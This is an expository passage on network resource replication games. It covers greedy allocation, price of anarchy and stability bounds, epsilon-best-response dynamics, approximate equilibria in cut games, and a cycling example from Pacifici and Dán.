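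Adding this inequality up over all agents shows that the social cost is at most three times the optimum. The same inequality makes the result a 3-approximate equilibrium, meaning that no agent can cut its cost by more than a factor of 3 by switching alone. No agent could do so even if all the others rearranged their resources for its benefit. In the worst known example, a network that the next section describes, the algorithm's social cost is close to twice the optimum.

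Because the bound holds for each agent separately, it also holds for any weighted sum of the agents' costs. It therefore applies even when some agents make many more requests than others, as long as each agent requests all resources equally often. It also applies to agents with several slots, because the factor of 3 still holds when we weight their single-slot copies so that each original agent counts once.

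The proof does not depend on the order of the agents, so the algorithm also works when agents join one by one and choose on arrival. According to *Distributed Computation for the Non-metric Data Placement Problem using Glauber Dynamics* (2022), the result stays within a factor of 3 of what a planner who knows all the arrivals in advance could achieve, even if an adversary chooses the arrival order.

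By contrast, the argument needs equal demand, because it infers that $x$ cannot be far away when $u$ passes over it. With unequal demand, $u$ might have little use for $x$ and pass over it at any distance, and agent $i$, who may need $x$ badly, would have to fetch it from there. Whether some version of the greedy algorithm guarantees a constant factor for unequal demand is still open, as Etesami's 2026 paper notes.

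### What a turn costs

Etesami first described the algorithm as running in linear time, $O(n)$, which counts the turns but not the work within each turn. An agent must know how far away the nearest copy of each resource is, and one simple way to find out is to look up its distance to every agent that has already chosen. For 1,000 agents, this takes 1,000 turns but 499,500 look-ups. The journal version, *Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Resource Allocation and Nash Equilibrium over Networks* (Etesami, 2020), gives the running time as $O(kn^2)$.

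This still takes much less computation than methods that begin with a fractional allocation. The standard linear program for the planner's problem has one variable for every combination of agent, supplier and resource, or eight million variables for a thousand agents and eight resources.

### Storing resources at random

On networks where agents have many neighbours, the planner can get close to the optimum without any look-ups. Suppose each agent independently picks one of the $k$ resources uniformly at random. Etesami and Başar use the average cost of such a draw as an upper bound on the optimal social cost, since at least one allocation must have a cost no higher than the average.

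The expected distance from agent $i$ to resource $x$ is the sum, over $r=1,2,\dots$, of the probability that $x$ is at least $r$ steps away. For $r=1$ this is the probability that $i$ itself doesn't store $x$, which is $1-1/k$. For $r=2$, neither $i$ nor any of its $d_i$ neighbours may store $x$, which has probability $(1-1/k)^{d_i+1}$. Each further step brings in more agents, and the terms from $r=2$ on add up to at most $(k-1)(1-1/k)^{d_i}$. Summing over all resources and agents gives

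$$C(\text{optimum})\leq n(k-1)+k(k-1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{d_i}.$$

Etesami and Başar give $n(2k-1)$ as the first term. Their sum starts at $r=0$ instead of $r=1$, which adds one unnecessary step for each agent-resource pair, or $nk$ in total.

The correction matters most on networks with many links. With five resources and 20 neighbours per agent, the bound is $4+20\times0.8^{20}\approx4.23$ per agent, while no agent's cost can be below 4. Random storage is therefore within 6 percent of the optimum on average. The printed formula would give 9.23, more than twice the minimum. An agent finds all four missing resources among its neighbours with a probability of about 95 percent, so a few agents have noticeably higher costs than the average. The greedy algorithm's guarantee is weaker for the total here, but it holds for every agent.

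The bound quickly becomes less useful as agents have fewer links. It is about 6.1 with ten neighbours per agent and about 12.2 with four. For the whole six-agent row with three resources, it is 30.7, more than twice the optimum. This is also more than the total of 26 for the allocation $(a,a,b,b,c,c)$, in which every agent stores the same resource as a neighbour.

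## How much an equilibrium can cost compared with the optimum

Etesami and Başar proved that the social cost of an equilibrium is at most three times the optimum, for every network and every number of resources. In the worst networks they found, the ratio comes close to 2, so the worst-case ratio is between 2 and 3.

### Why the ratio never exceeds 3

The proof has the same form as the one for the greedy algorithm. Again, let $s$ be the smallest distance such that two agents within $s$ of agent $i$ store the same resource. Let $q$ be the number of agents at distance less than $s$ from $i$, including $i$ itself, and let $L$ be the sum of their distances from $i$. The only new part is the reason every resource lies within $3s$ of $i$.

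1. At an equilibrium, every resource is within an agent's own radius, since the agent would otherwise switch.
2. Two agents $u$ and $v$ within $s$ of $i$ store the same resource. They are at most $2s$ apart, so the radius of $u$ is at most $2s$.
3. By step 1, every resource is within $2s$ of $u$, and therefore within $3s$ of $i$.

As before, agent $i$'s cost in equilibrium is at most $L+3s(k-q)$, and its cost in any allocation is at least $L+s(k-q)$. Summing over all agents shows that the total cost of an equilibrium is at most 3 times the optimum.

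Etesami and Başar give the number of remaining resources as $k-1-q$, which counts agent $i$ twice. It should be $k-q$. For agent 1 in the equilibrium $(a,b,c,b,c,a)$ on the six-agent row, $s=3$, $q=3$ and $L=3$. The correct bound is 3, which equals the agent's cost, while the printed one is $3-9=-6$. The ratio of 3 still holds after the correction.

### One agent can pay almost three times its minimum

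The inequality holds for each agent separately, so no agent's cost at equilibrium is more than three times its lowest conceivable cost. The factor of 3 is the best possible bound for a single agent.

One example has ten resources and 18 agents. Agent $i$ has nine neighbours, who all store resource $a$. These nine are also linked to agent $w$, and $w$ is linked to seven more agents. Agents $i$, $w$ and these seven each store a different one of the other nine resources.

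This is an equilibrium. Nine agents are sole holders, and a sole holder never gains by switching. The nine agents with $a$ are two steps from one another and have every other resource within two steps, so they don't gain either. But agent $i$ has cost $1+2+7\times3=24$, and its cost would be only 9 if its nine neighbours held everything it needs. With more resources, the same design brings this ratio, here $24/9$, arbitrarily close to 3.

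The social cost of the network as a whole is at most about 8% above the optimum. It is 304, and no allocation can cost less than 281 because most agents have too few neighbours to do much better. A proof that lowers the bound of 3 on the price of anarchy would therefore have to show that agents as badly off as $i$ cannot make up most of a network.

### A network where selfish play costs almost twice the optimum

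Etesami and Başar's example has a small core of $k-1$ agents, all linked to one another, and a large periphery of $m(k-1)$ agents, each linked to every core agent and to no one else. Any two peripheral agents are two steps apart.

In the bad equilibrium, all core agents store the same resource $a$, and the outer agents divide the other $k-1$ resources among themselves, with $m$ copies of each. In the optimal allocation, the core agents store $k-1$ different resources and all outer agents store the remaining resource. The table gives the costs for $k=10$ and $m=100$.

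| | Number of agents | Cost per agent, bad equilibrium | Cost per agent, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $k-1=9$ | $k-1=9$ | $k-1=9$ |
| Outer | $m(k-1)=900$ | $2k-3=17$ | $k-1=9$ |
| Social cost | | 15,381 | 8,181 |

The second allocation is optimal because no agent can ever pay less than $k-1$. The ratio of the two social costs is

$$2-\frac{m+k-1}{(m+1)(k-1)},$$

which is 1.88 here and approaches 2 as $m$ and $k$ grow.

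No agent can lower its cost by deviating alone from the bad equilibrium. An outer agent is one step from $a$ and two steps from every other resource, including the nearest other copy of its own. A core agent already has the minimum cost. The outer agents would benefit if the core agents stored different resources, but the core agents would not lower their own costs by switching.

The core agents have no reason to refuse either, since a core agent that swaps $a$ for $b$ still has cost 9. That swap would save one step for each of the 800 outer agents that store neither $a$ nor $b$. The 100 outer agents that store $b$ would then have a neighbor with the same resource and would switch to another. After eight such swaps by core agents, and the selfish moves that follow them, the network reaches the optimum.

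The bad ratio does not depend on ties. If we remove the links between core agents, the core agents are two steps apart and strictly prefer to keep $a$, because every other resource is one step away. The equilibrium still costs 15,381. Storing nine different resources in the core and the tenth outside it now costs 8,253, so the ratio is at least 1.86.

The greedy algorithm can also end in the bad allocation. Suppose one core agent and nine outer agents choose first and take ten different resources. Every later core agent then has all resources one step away and may take $a$, and every later outer agent may take any resource except $a$. With $m=k-1$, Etesami calculates that the algorithm's ratio is $2-2/k$.

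### The gap between 2 and 3

Etesami and Başar (2015) prove that the price of anarchy is at most 3 and that it can come close to 2. They refer to a full version of the paper whose title includes "a tight bound on its price of anarchy", but the abstract of the journal version, *Price of anarchy and an approximation algorithm* (Etesami and Başar, 2017), still gives 3 as the upper bound and mentions no matching example. The gap between 2 and 3 appears to be open for networks in general.

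On networks where every agent has at least $k-1$ neighbours, an agent's minimum cost is $k-1$, and the following count shows that the price of anarchy is at most 2.

At an equilibrium on such a network, every resource is at most three steps from every agent. If an agent and its neighbours all store different resources, they hold all $k$ of them. Otherwise $s$ is at most 1, and step 3 of the proof applies. An agent's cost would be $2(k-1)$ if every resource it does not store were two steps away. Each resource at one step lowers this cost by 1, and each resource at three steps raises it by 1. So it is enough to show that, counted over all agents, there are at least as many resources at one step as at three.

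- Call an agent remote if some resource is three steps away from it. Its radius is at least 3, so nobody within two steps stores the same resource as it does.
- Suppose $t$ resources are three steps from a remote agent. Its neighbours, of whom there are at least $k-1$, then store at most $k-1-t$ different resources. So at least $t$ of them share a resource with another neighbour. Those agents have a radius of at most 2 and are not remote.
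- The number of links between remote and non-remote agents is therefore at least the number of three-step resources.
- If a non-remote agent has links to several remote agents, those remote agents are within two steps of one another and store different resources. Each link thus gives the non-remote agent another resource at one step.

The core-and-periphery network meets the condition, since each outer agent has exactly $k-1$ neighbours. So 2 is the exact limit for networks this dense. The least-best-response rule also needs at most $2n$ moves on these networks. When an agent has fewer neighbours, even its minimum cost includes distances of two steps or more, so the counting argument no longer works as it stands.

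### The best equilibrium

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of an optimal allocation, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The price of stability matters if someone can choose where the agents start. It is 1 on trees, because every optimal allocation on a tree is an equilibrium, and 1 with two resources, because every equilibrium is then optimal.

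Even on trees, agents who start from a bad allocation may end up with a total cost well above the optimum. On a long row with three resources, repeating the pattern $a,b,a,b,c,b,c,a,c$ gives an equilibrium in which two out of three agents have the same resource on both sides, and so have cost 3 instead of 2. The total cost is a third higher than at the optimum, which repeats $a,b,c$. No equilibrium on a long row is worse, because if three consecutive agents each had the same resource on both sides, the middle one would be so far from the third resource that it would lower its cost by switching to it.

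On other networks, even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. One example has eleven resources and two groups of ten agents, with each agent linked to everyone in the other group and to nobody in its own.

At an equilibrium, the two groups have no resource in common. An agent whose resource also appeared in the other group would have radius 1, so its ten neighbours would have to hold all eleven resources, which is impossible. If one group holds $p$ different resources and the other $11-p$, each agent in the first group has cost $9+p$ and each in the second has cost $20-p$. Every equilibrium therefore has social cost 290.

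A planner can do better by having the groups store overlapping sets of resources. If the first group stores resources 1 to 10 and the second stores resources 2 to 11, one agent in each group has a cost of 10 and the other nine have a cost of 11, for a social cost of 218. But this allocation isn't stable. An agent in the first group that stores resource 5 has a duplicate one step away, while resource 1 is two steps away. Switching to resource 1 lowers its cost by 1, but nine agents in the other group must then each go one step further for resource 5.

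The price of stability of this network is therefore at least $290/218$, or about 1.33. With $t$ agents in each group and $t+1$ resources, the ratio approaches 1.5 as $t$ grows. So no starting point or rule about who moves next can guarantee that selfish play ends at the optimum.

### What the bound depends on

The proof doesn't rely on distances being numbers of links, so it also holds when links have different lengths. But it does need the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are at distance 2, agents 3 and 4 are at distance 100, all other pairs are at distance 1, and agents can fetch resources only directly. If agents 1 and 2 store $a$, agent 3 stores $b$ and agent 4 stores $c$, nobody gains by switching, and the social cost is 206. If agents 3 and 4 store $a$ instead, and agents 1 and 2 store $b$ and $c$, the social cost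 is 10. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the ratio of these costs as large as we like.

The proof also requires all agents to want the same resources. Step 1 fails if an agent near $i$ does not want the resources that $i$ wants. Suppose 100 agents are at distance 1 from one another, and a server that holds everything is at distance 100. Each agent wants one popular film and one that nobody else wants. It is an equilibrium for every agent to store its private film and get the popular one from the server, at a social cost of 10,000. An agent that stored the popular film instead would have to get its private film from the server, so its own cost would stay at 100. But the other 99 agents could then get the popular film at distance 1, and the social cost would fall to 199.

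*Selfish Caching Games on Directed Graphs* (2020) reports the same contrast in a related game on one-way links. The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily bad if agents can have any request patterns, but it is bounded if all agents have the same pattern.

### When storing a copy costs money

In the game that Chun and colleagues studied, servers have unlimited space but incur a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each copy they store. Suppose there are two clusters of $n/2$ servers, with distance 0 inside a cluster and $\alpha-1$ between them. Once one server has a file, no server in the other cluster will store a copy, because the copy would cost $\alpha$ and save it only $\alpha-1$. The social cost is then $\alpha+(\alpha-1)n/2$, whereas one copy in each cluster would cost $2\alpha$. With 100 servers and $\alpha=10$, these costs are 460 and 20. Every equilibrium has the higher cost, so the price of stability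 grows in proportion to $n$, as does the price of anarchy.

Chun and colleagues distinguish two sources of loss, too few copies and copies in the wrong places. In the replication game, slots are free and agents save nothing by leaving them empty, so only misplaced copies can raise the cost. On a row of $n$ servers, the bound on the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost grows like $\sqrt n$ in the storage-cost game but stays at 3 in the replication game. In the storage-cost game, however, the ratio is at most 2 on a star and 1 on a complete graph. In Chun and colleagues' simulations of 100 servers on two kinds of internet-like networks, the worst equilibria observed cost about 3 times and 2.3 times the optimum.

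If servers may pay one another to store a copy, the optimum is always an equilibrium. In the two-cluster example, it is enough for each server to pay $2/n$ to the server that stores the file in its cluster. But every equilibrium of the game without payments is still an equilibrium, so the worst equilibrium is at least as bad as before.

### When an improvement takes two

Lee, Livanos and colleagues (2018), in *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks*, studied a game in which each agent has a fixed amount of time and proposes how much of it to spend with each neighbour. Two neighbours then spend the smaller of their two proposed amounts together. Agents value their neighbours differently, and extra time with the same neighbour brings less and less benefit. The social optimum is the largest possible total benefit, and the price of anarchy is that total divided by the total at the worst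 equilibrium.

In this game an optimal arrangement is always an equilibrium. In any optimal set of proposals, lowering each one that exceeds the neighbour's proposal until the two match changes nobody's actual time. No agent can then gain by changing only its own proposals, because nobody can get more time with a neighbour than that neighbour offers. The price of stability is therefore 1.

But the same reasoning applies to any set of matching proposals, however poor. If nobody offers any time to anybody, nobody can improve things alone. Lee and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is unbounded even if all agents use nearly all their time. Their agents stand on a grid and give a weight of $\frac12-\varepsilon$ to each neighbour above and below, and $\varepsilon$ to each neighbour on the left and right. If everyone spends nearly all their time with the neighbours on the left and right,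 the proposals match and the arrangement is an equilibrium. With one unit of time per agent, favouring the neighbours above and below instead is worth about 17 times as much for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 167 times as much for $\varepsilon=0.001$.

In the replication game, an agent that is far from some resource can store it without anyone's consent. It will do so whenever a duplicate of its own resource is closer than that resource, so shortages cannot last. In the time game, two agents who would prefer to meet must both change their proposals, but best responses change only one agent's proposals at a time.

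Typical results are much better than the worst case. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of best-response play on a ten-by-ten grid with random preferences and random starting proposals. When agents kept any time their neighbours had not accepted, play ended at an average of 81 percent of the optimal total. When they continued to offer that time to neighbours, in case someone later had time to spare, the average was 91 percent.

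## Allowing only large improvements

In ordinary best-response play, an agent switches even if its radius grows by only one step, and long runs could in principle consist mostly of such small gains. Etesami and Başar (2015) study an $\varepsilon$-best-response rule, under which an agent may switch only if its best response makes its radius at least $\varepsilon$ times as large, for a fixed $\varepsilon>1$. Play can start from any allocation, agents can move in any order, and play ends when no agent can make a large enough gain.

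In the first run on the row of six agents, the movers raised their radii from 1 to 4, from 1 to 4, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. With $\varepsilon=2$ the rule allows the first three moves and forbids the fourth. Play stops at $(c,a,c,b,c,a)$ with a social cost of 17, whereas ordinary play reaches an equilibrium with a social cost of 15. With $\varepsilon=e\approx 2.72$ the third move is also too small, and play stops at a social cost of 16. So a stricter rule can happen to end at an allocation with a lower social cost.

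If $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, the rule allows every selfish move. On a network of diameter 10, this holds for any $\varepsilon$ up to $10/9$, because the smallest relative gain is from radius 9 to radius 10. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, an agent with radius 3 needs a resource at least five steps away, and an agent with radius 7 or more can't move at all.

### Fewer levels to climb

The radii fall into levels, where level $i$ contains the radii from $\varepsilon^i$ up to but not including $\varepsilon^{i+1}$. With $D=10$ and $\varepsilon=2$, levels 0 to 3 contain the radii 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–10. In general there are $\ell+1$ levels, where $\ell$ is $\log_\varepsilon D$ rounded down.

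A mover always climbs at least one level. As in ordinary play, its switch never pushes another agent's radius below the mover's new one, so nobody drops to the level the mover has left or to a lower one. The sorted list of levels therefore rises in dictionary order at every move, just as the sorted list of radii does, but it can take only

$$\binom{n+\ell}{\ell}$$

values. The exponent of $n$ falls from about $D$ to about $\log_\varepsilon D$. For a thousand agents in a row, where $D=999$, there are about $10^{600}$ sorted lists of radii. With $\varepsilon=e$ there are only about $1.4\times10^{15}$ lists of levels.

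The rule needs a small addition to handle resources that nobody stores. Suppose two linked agents both store $a$ and nobody stores $b$. If either agent switched to $b$, its radius would stay at $D=1$ by the convention for sole holders, so the rule would forbid the switch and $b$ would stay missing. Letting agents take up missing resources freely solves this. Such switches happen at most $k-1$ times and shrink nobody's radius.

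### The potential

Etesami and Başar use a single number instead of a list. Let $a=\log_\varepsilon n$ and

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i^{\,a}}.$$

An agent with a small radius contributes much more to $R$ than one with a large radius. Suppose the mover's radius grows from $r$ to $r'\geq\varepsilon r$.

1. Since $\varepsilon^a=n$, the mover's term shrinks from $1/r^a$ to at most $1/(nr^a)$.
2. Agents with a radius below $r'$ do not lose any of it, so their terms do not grow.
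3. Agents with a radius of at least $r'$ may lose some, but they stay at $r'$ or above. Each of their terms grows by less than $1/(nr^a)$.
4. If there are at most $n-2$ agents of the kind in step 3, $R$ falls by at least $1/(nr^a)$, which is at least $1/(nD^a)$.

$R$ is never more than $n$ and always positive, so such moves can happen at most $n^2D^{\log_\varepsilon n}$ times.

If all $n-1$ other agents have a radius of at least $r'$, the calculation shows only that $R$ does not rise, so Etesami and Başar treat this case separately. Here the mover had the smallest radius in the network before the move, and every radius is at least $r'$ afterward. The smallest radius never falls, so this can happen at most $D$ times, which does not change the order of the bound.

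A slightly larger exponent makes the special case unnecessary. With $a=\log_\varepsilon(2n)$, the mover's term shrinks by a factor of at least $2n$. The terms of the other agents then grow by at most $(n-1)/(2nr^a)$ in total, so every move lowers $R$ by at least

$$\frac{1}{r^a}\left(1-\frac{1}{2n}-\frac{n-1}{2n}\right)=\frac{1}{2r^a}.$$

This gives at most $2n\,D^{\log_\varepsilon(2n)}$ moves. The new radius cannot exceed $D$, so $r$ is at most $D/\varepsilon$. Using this bound in place of $r\leq D$ removes the factor $2n$ and leaves a bound of $D^{\log_\varepsilon(2n)}$ moves.

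For $\varepsilon=e$, Etesami and Başar's bound becomes $n^{2+\ln D}$, which is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

### The cost of the final allocation

Etesami and Başar prove that the final social cost is at most $2\varepsilon+1$ times the optimum. Their proof changes one step of the argument for equilibria. When play ends, each agent has every resource within $\varepsilon$ times its radius, since otherwise it could still switch. Let $s$ again be the smallest distance from agent $i$ within which two agents hold the same resource. Each of these two now has every resource within $2\varepsilon s$ instead of $2s$, so agent $i$ has every resource within $(2\varepsilon+1)s$ instead of $3s$. It follows as before that no agent's cost is more than $2\varepsilon+1$ times its minimum. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the factor approaches the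 3 that holds for exact equilibria.

Since this comparison holds for each agent, the final allocation is also a $(2\varepsilon+1)$-approximate equilibrium, and the factor can be tightened to $\varepsilon$. In the final allocation, any resource that an agent with radius $r$ could switch to is at a distance $r'<\varepsilon r$, so switching would save the agent $r'-r<(\varepsilon-1)r$. Its new cost would include the distance $r$ to the resource it gave up. The saving would therefore be less than $\varepsilon-1$ times the new cost, and the old cost less than $\varepsilon$ times the new one. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, no agent can cut its cost by more than a third.

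A threshold on costs instead of radii would not keep the social cost close to the optimum. Suppose 1,000 agents at distance 1 from one another all store $a$. Another 11 agents, at distance 1 from one another and 100 from the large group, store the remaining 11 of 12 resources. Each agent in the large group has cost 1,100 and could lower it only to 1,001, so the allocation is a 1.1-approximate equilibrium. Its social cost is 1,101,210. If the large group stored all 12 resources, the social cost would be 12,210, about 90 times less. Nobody could move under a rule that allowed only cost reductions of more than ten percent. Under the rule on radii, an agent can move from radius 1 to radius 100 for any $\varepsilon$ up to 100.

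### Speed against quality

The table shows the bounds for a thousand agents on a network of diameter 10. The first row is for ordinary play, where the naive count is $n^D$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Social cost, at most this many times the optimum | Moves, Etesami and Başar | Moves, exponent $\log_\varepsilon(2n)$ | Moves, counting lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 3 | $10^{30}$ | | $3\times10^{21}$ |
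| 1.5 | 4 | $10^{23}$ | $6\times10^{18}$ | $8\times10^{12}$ |
| 2 | 5 | $10^{16}$ | $9\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{8}$ |
| $e$ | 6.44 | $10^{13}$ | $4\times10^{7}$ | $5\times10^{5}$ |

Etesami and Başar compare their bound with $n^D$, which makes the rule look more useful than their bound alone justifies. For $\varepsilon=1.5$, their bound of $10^{23}$ moves is larger than the limit of $3\times10^{21}$ that counting sorted lists already gives for ordinary play. Counting level lists does show a gain, by a factor of several hundred million.

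These figures are all upper bounds, so they are of little use for judging how long play usually takes. Etesami and Başar illustrate the rule with two moves on a network of ten agents and report no running times. Ordinary play may be just as fast, since no very long run of it is known.

The count of level lists also works for links of different lengths if $D$ is replaced by the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest. This ratio can be very large, and if it is $2^n$, then with $\varepsilon=2$ there are $n+1$ levels and the bound is exponential again. Agents with several slots need one extra level, because two copies of the same agent can store the same resource at distance 0. The potential $R$ is undefined at distance 0 because it would divide by zero.

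### What the rule adds to a greedy round

The greedy round guarantees a factor of 3 after $n$ turns, which is better than $2\varepsilon+1$ for every $\varepsilon>1$. A planner who can start from an empty network therefore has little reason to use the $\varepsilon$-rule.

Running the greedy round on a network already in use, however, would require all agents to give up their current choices at the same time and start again. The $\varepsilon$-rule can start from whatever the agents currently store, for example after some have left or new ones have joined. Each agent needs only its own radius and its distances to the resources, whereas the least-best-response rule requires agents to compare radii across the network.

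The $\varepsilon$-rule is also closer to how agents might behave on their own. Replacing a film takes time and bandwidth, which the model ignores, so a user may well keep the current film when the gain from switching is small.

The guarantees for individual agents also differ. After a greedy round, the known guarantee is that no agent can cut its cost by more than a factor of 3, whereas after play under the $\varepsilon$-rule the factor is $\varepsilon$. Playing under the $\varepsilon$-rule after a greedy round can lower the social cost. On the row of six, the bad greedy order ended at $(a,b,a,c,a,c)$ with a social cost of 21. With $\varepsilon=2$, only agent 6 may switch. It takes $b$, its radius grows from 2 to 4, and play stops at a social cost of 17. In general, such moves can also raise the social cost, so the guarantee on social cost after both steps is $2\varepsilon+1$ rather than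 3.

### Approximate equilibria in cut games

Researchers have used similar thresholds in cut games, where each agent owns a vertex of a weighted graph and chooses one of two sides. An agent's payoff is the total weight of its edges to the other side. An exact equilibrium is a split in which moving any single vertex would not increase the total weight of edges between the sides, and finding one is PLS-hard. In a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium, no agent can switch sides alone and raise its payoff by more than a factor of $\rho$.

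Allowing only large improvements does not guarantee that play settles quickly. *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games* (Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna, 2010) constructs a game in which groups of four agents act as the digits of a binary counter. From one starting state, every sequence of sufficiently large improvements takes the counter through the odd numbers up to $2^m-1$, where $m$ is the number of digits. With 49 digits, the game has 198 agents, and play passes through $2^{48}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, of these states even if each move must raise the mover's payoff by at least one percent.

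The construction works only for thresholds up to $1+1/(2m)$, so the threshold must approach 1 as the counter grows. Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin (2014) describe it in *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria* as covering every threshold below $21/20$, but for a fixed threshold it gives only games of limited size. It still rules out a running time that is polynomial in both the number of agents and the required precision.

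Payoffs in a cut game can differ by exponentially large factors, so an agent with light edges can make a large relative gain while adding almost nothing to the weight of the cut. The resource game on plain links avoids this problem because its radii range only from 1 to $D$, which is less than $n$.

The algorithms for cut games therefore sort the agents by the total weight of their edges. Bhalgat and colleagues put agents of similar weight into the same layer. If an agent has less than half of its weight on edges to its own and higher layers, they move it down one layer, and they prove that no agent has to move down twice. They then process the layers from heaviest to lightest. The agents in each layer make moves that improve their payoff by a small factor, ignoring all lighter layers, and then keep their choices permanently.

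Each agent ends up with about half of the weight it took into account, or about a quarter of its total weight. Switching could give it at most the other three quarters, so the result is a $(3+\delta)$-approximate equilibrium for any $\delta>0$, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The best factor known before this was the largest number of edges at any vertex, which can be $n-1$.

Some steps of this algorithm are not selfish moves, since an agent that ignores its lighter neighbours may lower its own payoff. Caragiannis and colleagues reach the same factor with selfish moves alone. They work on two neighbouring groups at a time:

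- Agents in the heavier group may switch only if their payoff more than triples, roughly.
- Agents in the lighter group may switch for almost any relative gain.
- When nobody can move, the heavier group's choices become final, and the lighter group becomes the heavier one of the next pair.

From any starting state, this takes on the order of $n^3/\delta^4$ moves. So there is always a short sequence of moves to an approximate equilibrium, even where uncoordinated moves could take exponentially long.

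The number 3 comes from how much the weight of the cut can differ between two equilibria. Suppose agents $x$ and $y$ are in a chain of three equal edges that connects a vertex fixed on the left to a vertex fixed on the right. If $x$ joins the left and $y$ the right, only the edge between them is cut. Neither gains by switching, because each would lose one cut edge and gain another. If $x$ and $y$ trade places, all three edges are cut. So when the lighter group settles, several of its agents switching at once could still triple the weight of the cut edges that involve them. The higher threshold for heavy agents limits how much this affects later stages.

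In *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming*, Caragiannis and Jiang (2022) lowered the factor to $(1+2\sqrt{13})/3$, or about 2.737, by letting groups of light agents switch together. They find these groups by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over vectors that computers can solve efficiently, and randomly rounding the solution. One inequality in the proof relies on numerical computation. The factor appears to be the best known for a polynomial-time method, but nobody has shown that such methods cannot achieve factors close to 1.

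In congestion games, by contrast, approximation doesn't help in general. If costs can jump as more agents use a resource, finding an equilibrium within any constant factor is PLS-complete. According to *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025), this holds even if each agent has only two options.

The results for cut games do not carry over to the resource game, although the exact equilibria of the two correspond when all distances differ. The weights $1,2,4,\dots$ record only the order of the distances. Suppose agents $A$ and $B$ store $a$, agents $C$ and $E$ store $b$, and the distances are as follows:

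| Pair | $AB$ | $AC$ | $BC$ | $BE$ | $AE$ | $CE$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
| Weight | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the cut game, $A$ could raise its payoff from 18 to 32 and $B$ from 12 to 32, while $C$ and $E$ would lose by switching. No player could raise its payoff by a factor of more than 2.67, so this allocation meets even the best guarantee for cut games. In the resource game, $A$'s cost of reaching $b$ is 100, and it could reduce this to 1 by storing $b$ itself.

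## Games in which only neighbours matter

In the replication game, a copy ten steps away still affects an agent's cost. In other systems, agents can get resources only from their neighbours, and each agent values the resources differently. Pacifici and Dán studied a game with both features in *Selfish Content Replication on Graphs*. The agents' moves can cycle forever, but if each agent has one slot, they can reach an equilibrium from any allocation by moving in the right order.

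### The model

Agent $i$ has $K_i$ slots and stores a different resource in each. Resource $r$ is worth $v_{ir}$ to agent $i$ if none of its neighbours stores $r$, and $\delta_i v_{ir}$ if at least one does, where $0 \le \delta_i < 1$. Each agent tries to maximise the total value of the resources it stores.

The values come from a caching problem. Suppose users ask agent $i$ for a file $w$ times a day. Each request costs $\alpha$ if the agent has the file, $\beta$ if it has to get the file from a neighbour and $\gamma$ if it has to go outside the group. Storing the file saves $w(\gamma-\alpha)$ if no neighbour has it and $w(\beta-\alpha)$ otherwise, so

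$$\delta_i=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}.$$

If a request costs 1 to serve locally, 4 from a neighbour and 10 from farther away, storing a file that is requested a hundred times a day saves 900 a day, or 300 if a neighbour already has it.

Internet providers that exchange traffic directly fit this description well. Each keeps popular files in its own cache, can use a neighbour's copy at little more than the cost of using its own, and has to get anything else over an expensive outside connection. A second neighbour with the same file does not reduce the provider's costs any further.

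The model fits radio transmitters choosing channels less exactly. It allows for the fact that a channel may be good at one site and poor at another, and that a nearby transmitter on the same channel reduces its value. But it applies the same reduction factor for one nearby transmitter as for five, although five usually reduce the value more.

In the replication game, all agents need every resource equally and every distance matters. If all agents here had the same values and the same factor $\delta$, the replication game's sorted-list proof would still work. An agent that switches to a resource a neighbour already stores gets $\delta v_r$ from it, and the neighbour's payoff also falls to $\delta v_r$, which is no lower than the mover's. The list of all agents' payoffs, sorted from lowest to highest, therefore increases lexicographically with every move. This no longer holds when agents value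 resources differently.

### Eight agents that never settle

Pacifici and Dán's example has four agents in a ring, 1–2–3–4, and four outer agents. Agent 5 is linked only to agent 1, agent 6 to agent 2, agent 7 to agent 3 and agent 8 to agent 4. Everyone has one slot, and we can set $\delta=\frac12$ for all of them. The ring agents want two resources each:

| Agent | Favourite, worth 3 | Second choice, worth 2 |
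|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ | $a$ |
| 2 | $c$ | $b$ |
| 3 | $d$ | $c$ |
| 4 | $a$ | $d$ |

The outer agents 5, 6, 7 and 8 want only $b$, $c$, $d$ and $a$ respectively, so they store these and never change. Each ring agent thus has an outer neighbour that stores its favourite, so the favourite is always worth 1.5 to the ring agent instead of 3.

The second choice is worth 2 if no neighbour stores it and 1 if one does. Agent 1's second choice is $a$, and the only neighbour that could store $a$ is agent 4, whose favourite it is. So agent 1's best response is to take its favourite if agent 4 has taken its own favourite, and its second choice otherwise. The same holds around the ring, so each ring agent takes its favourite exactly when the agent before it has done so.

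| Move | Agents 1 to 4 | Worth to the mover |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(a,b,d,a)$ | |
| Agent 3 takes $c$ | $(a,b,c,a)$ | 1.5 to 2 |
| Agent 1 takes $b$ | $(b,b,c,a)$ | 1 to 1.5 |
| Agent 4 takes $d$ | $(b,b,c,d)$ | 1.5 to 2 |
| Agent 2 takes $c$ | $(b,c,c,d)$ | 1 to 1.5 |
| Agent 1 takes $a$ | $(a,c,c,d)$ | 1.5 to 2 |
| Agent 3 takes $d$ | $(a,c,d,d)$ | 1 to 1.5 |
| Agent 2 takes $b$ | $(a,b,d,d)$ | 1.5 to 2 |
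| Agent 4 takes $a$ | $(a,b,d,a)$ | 1 to 1.5 |

Every move is a best response, and the eighth returns the agents to their starting allocation. This game therefore has no potential function, because the function would have to be higher after the eighth move than at the start, even though the allocation is the same.

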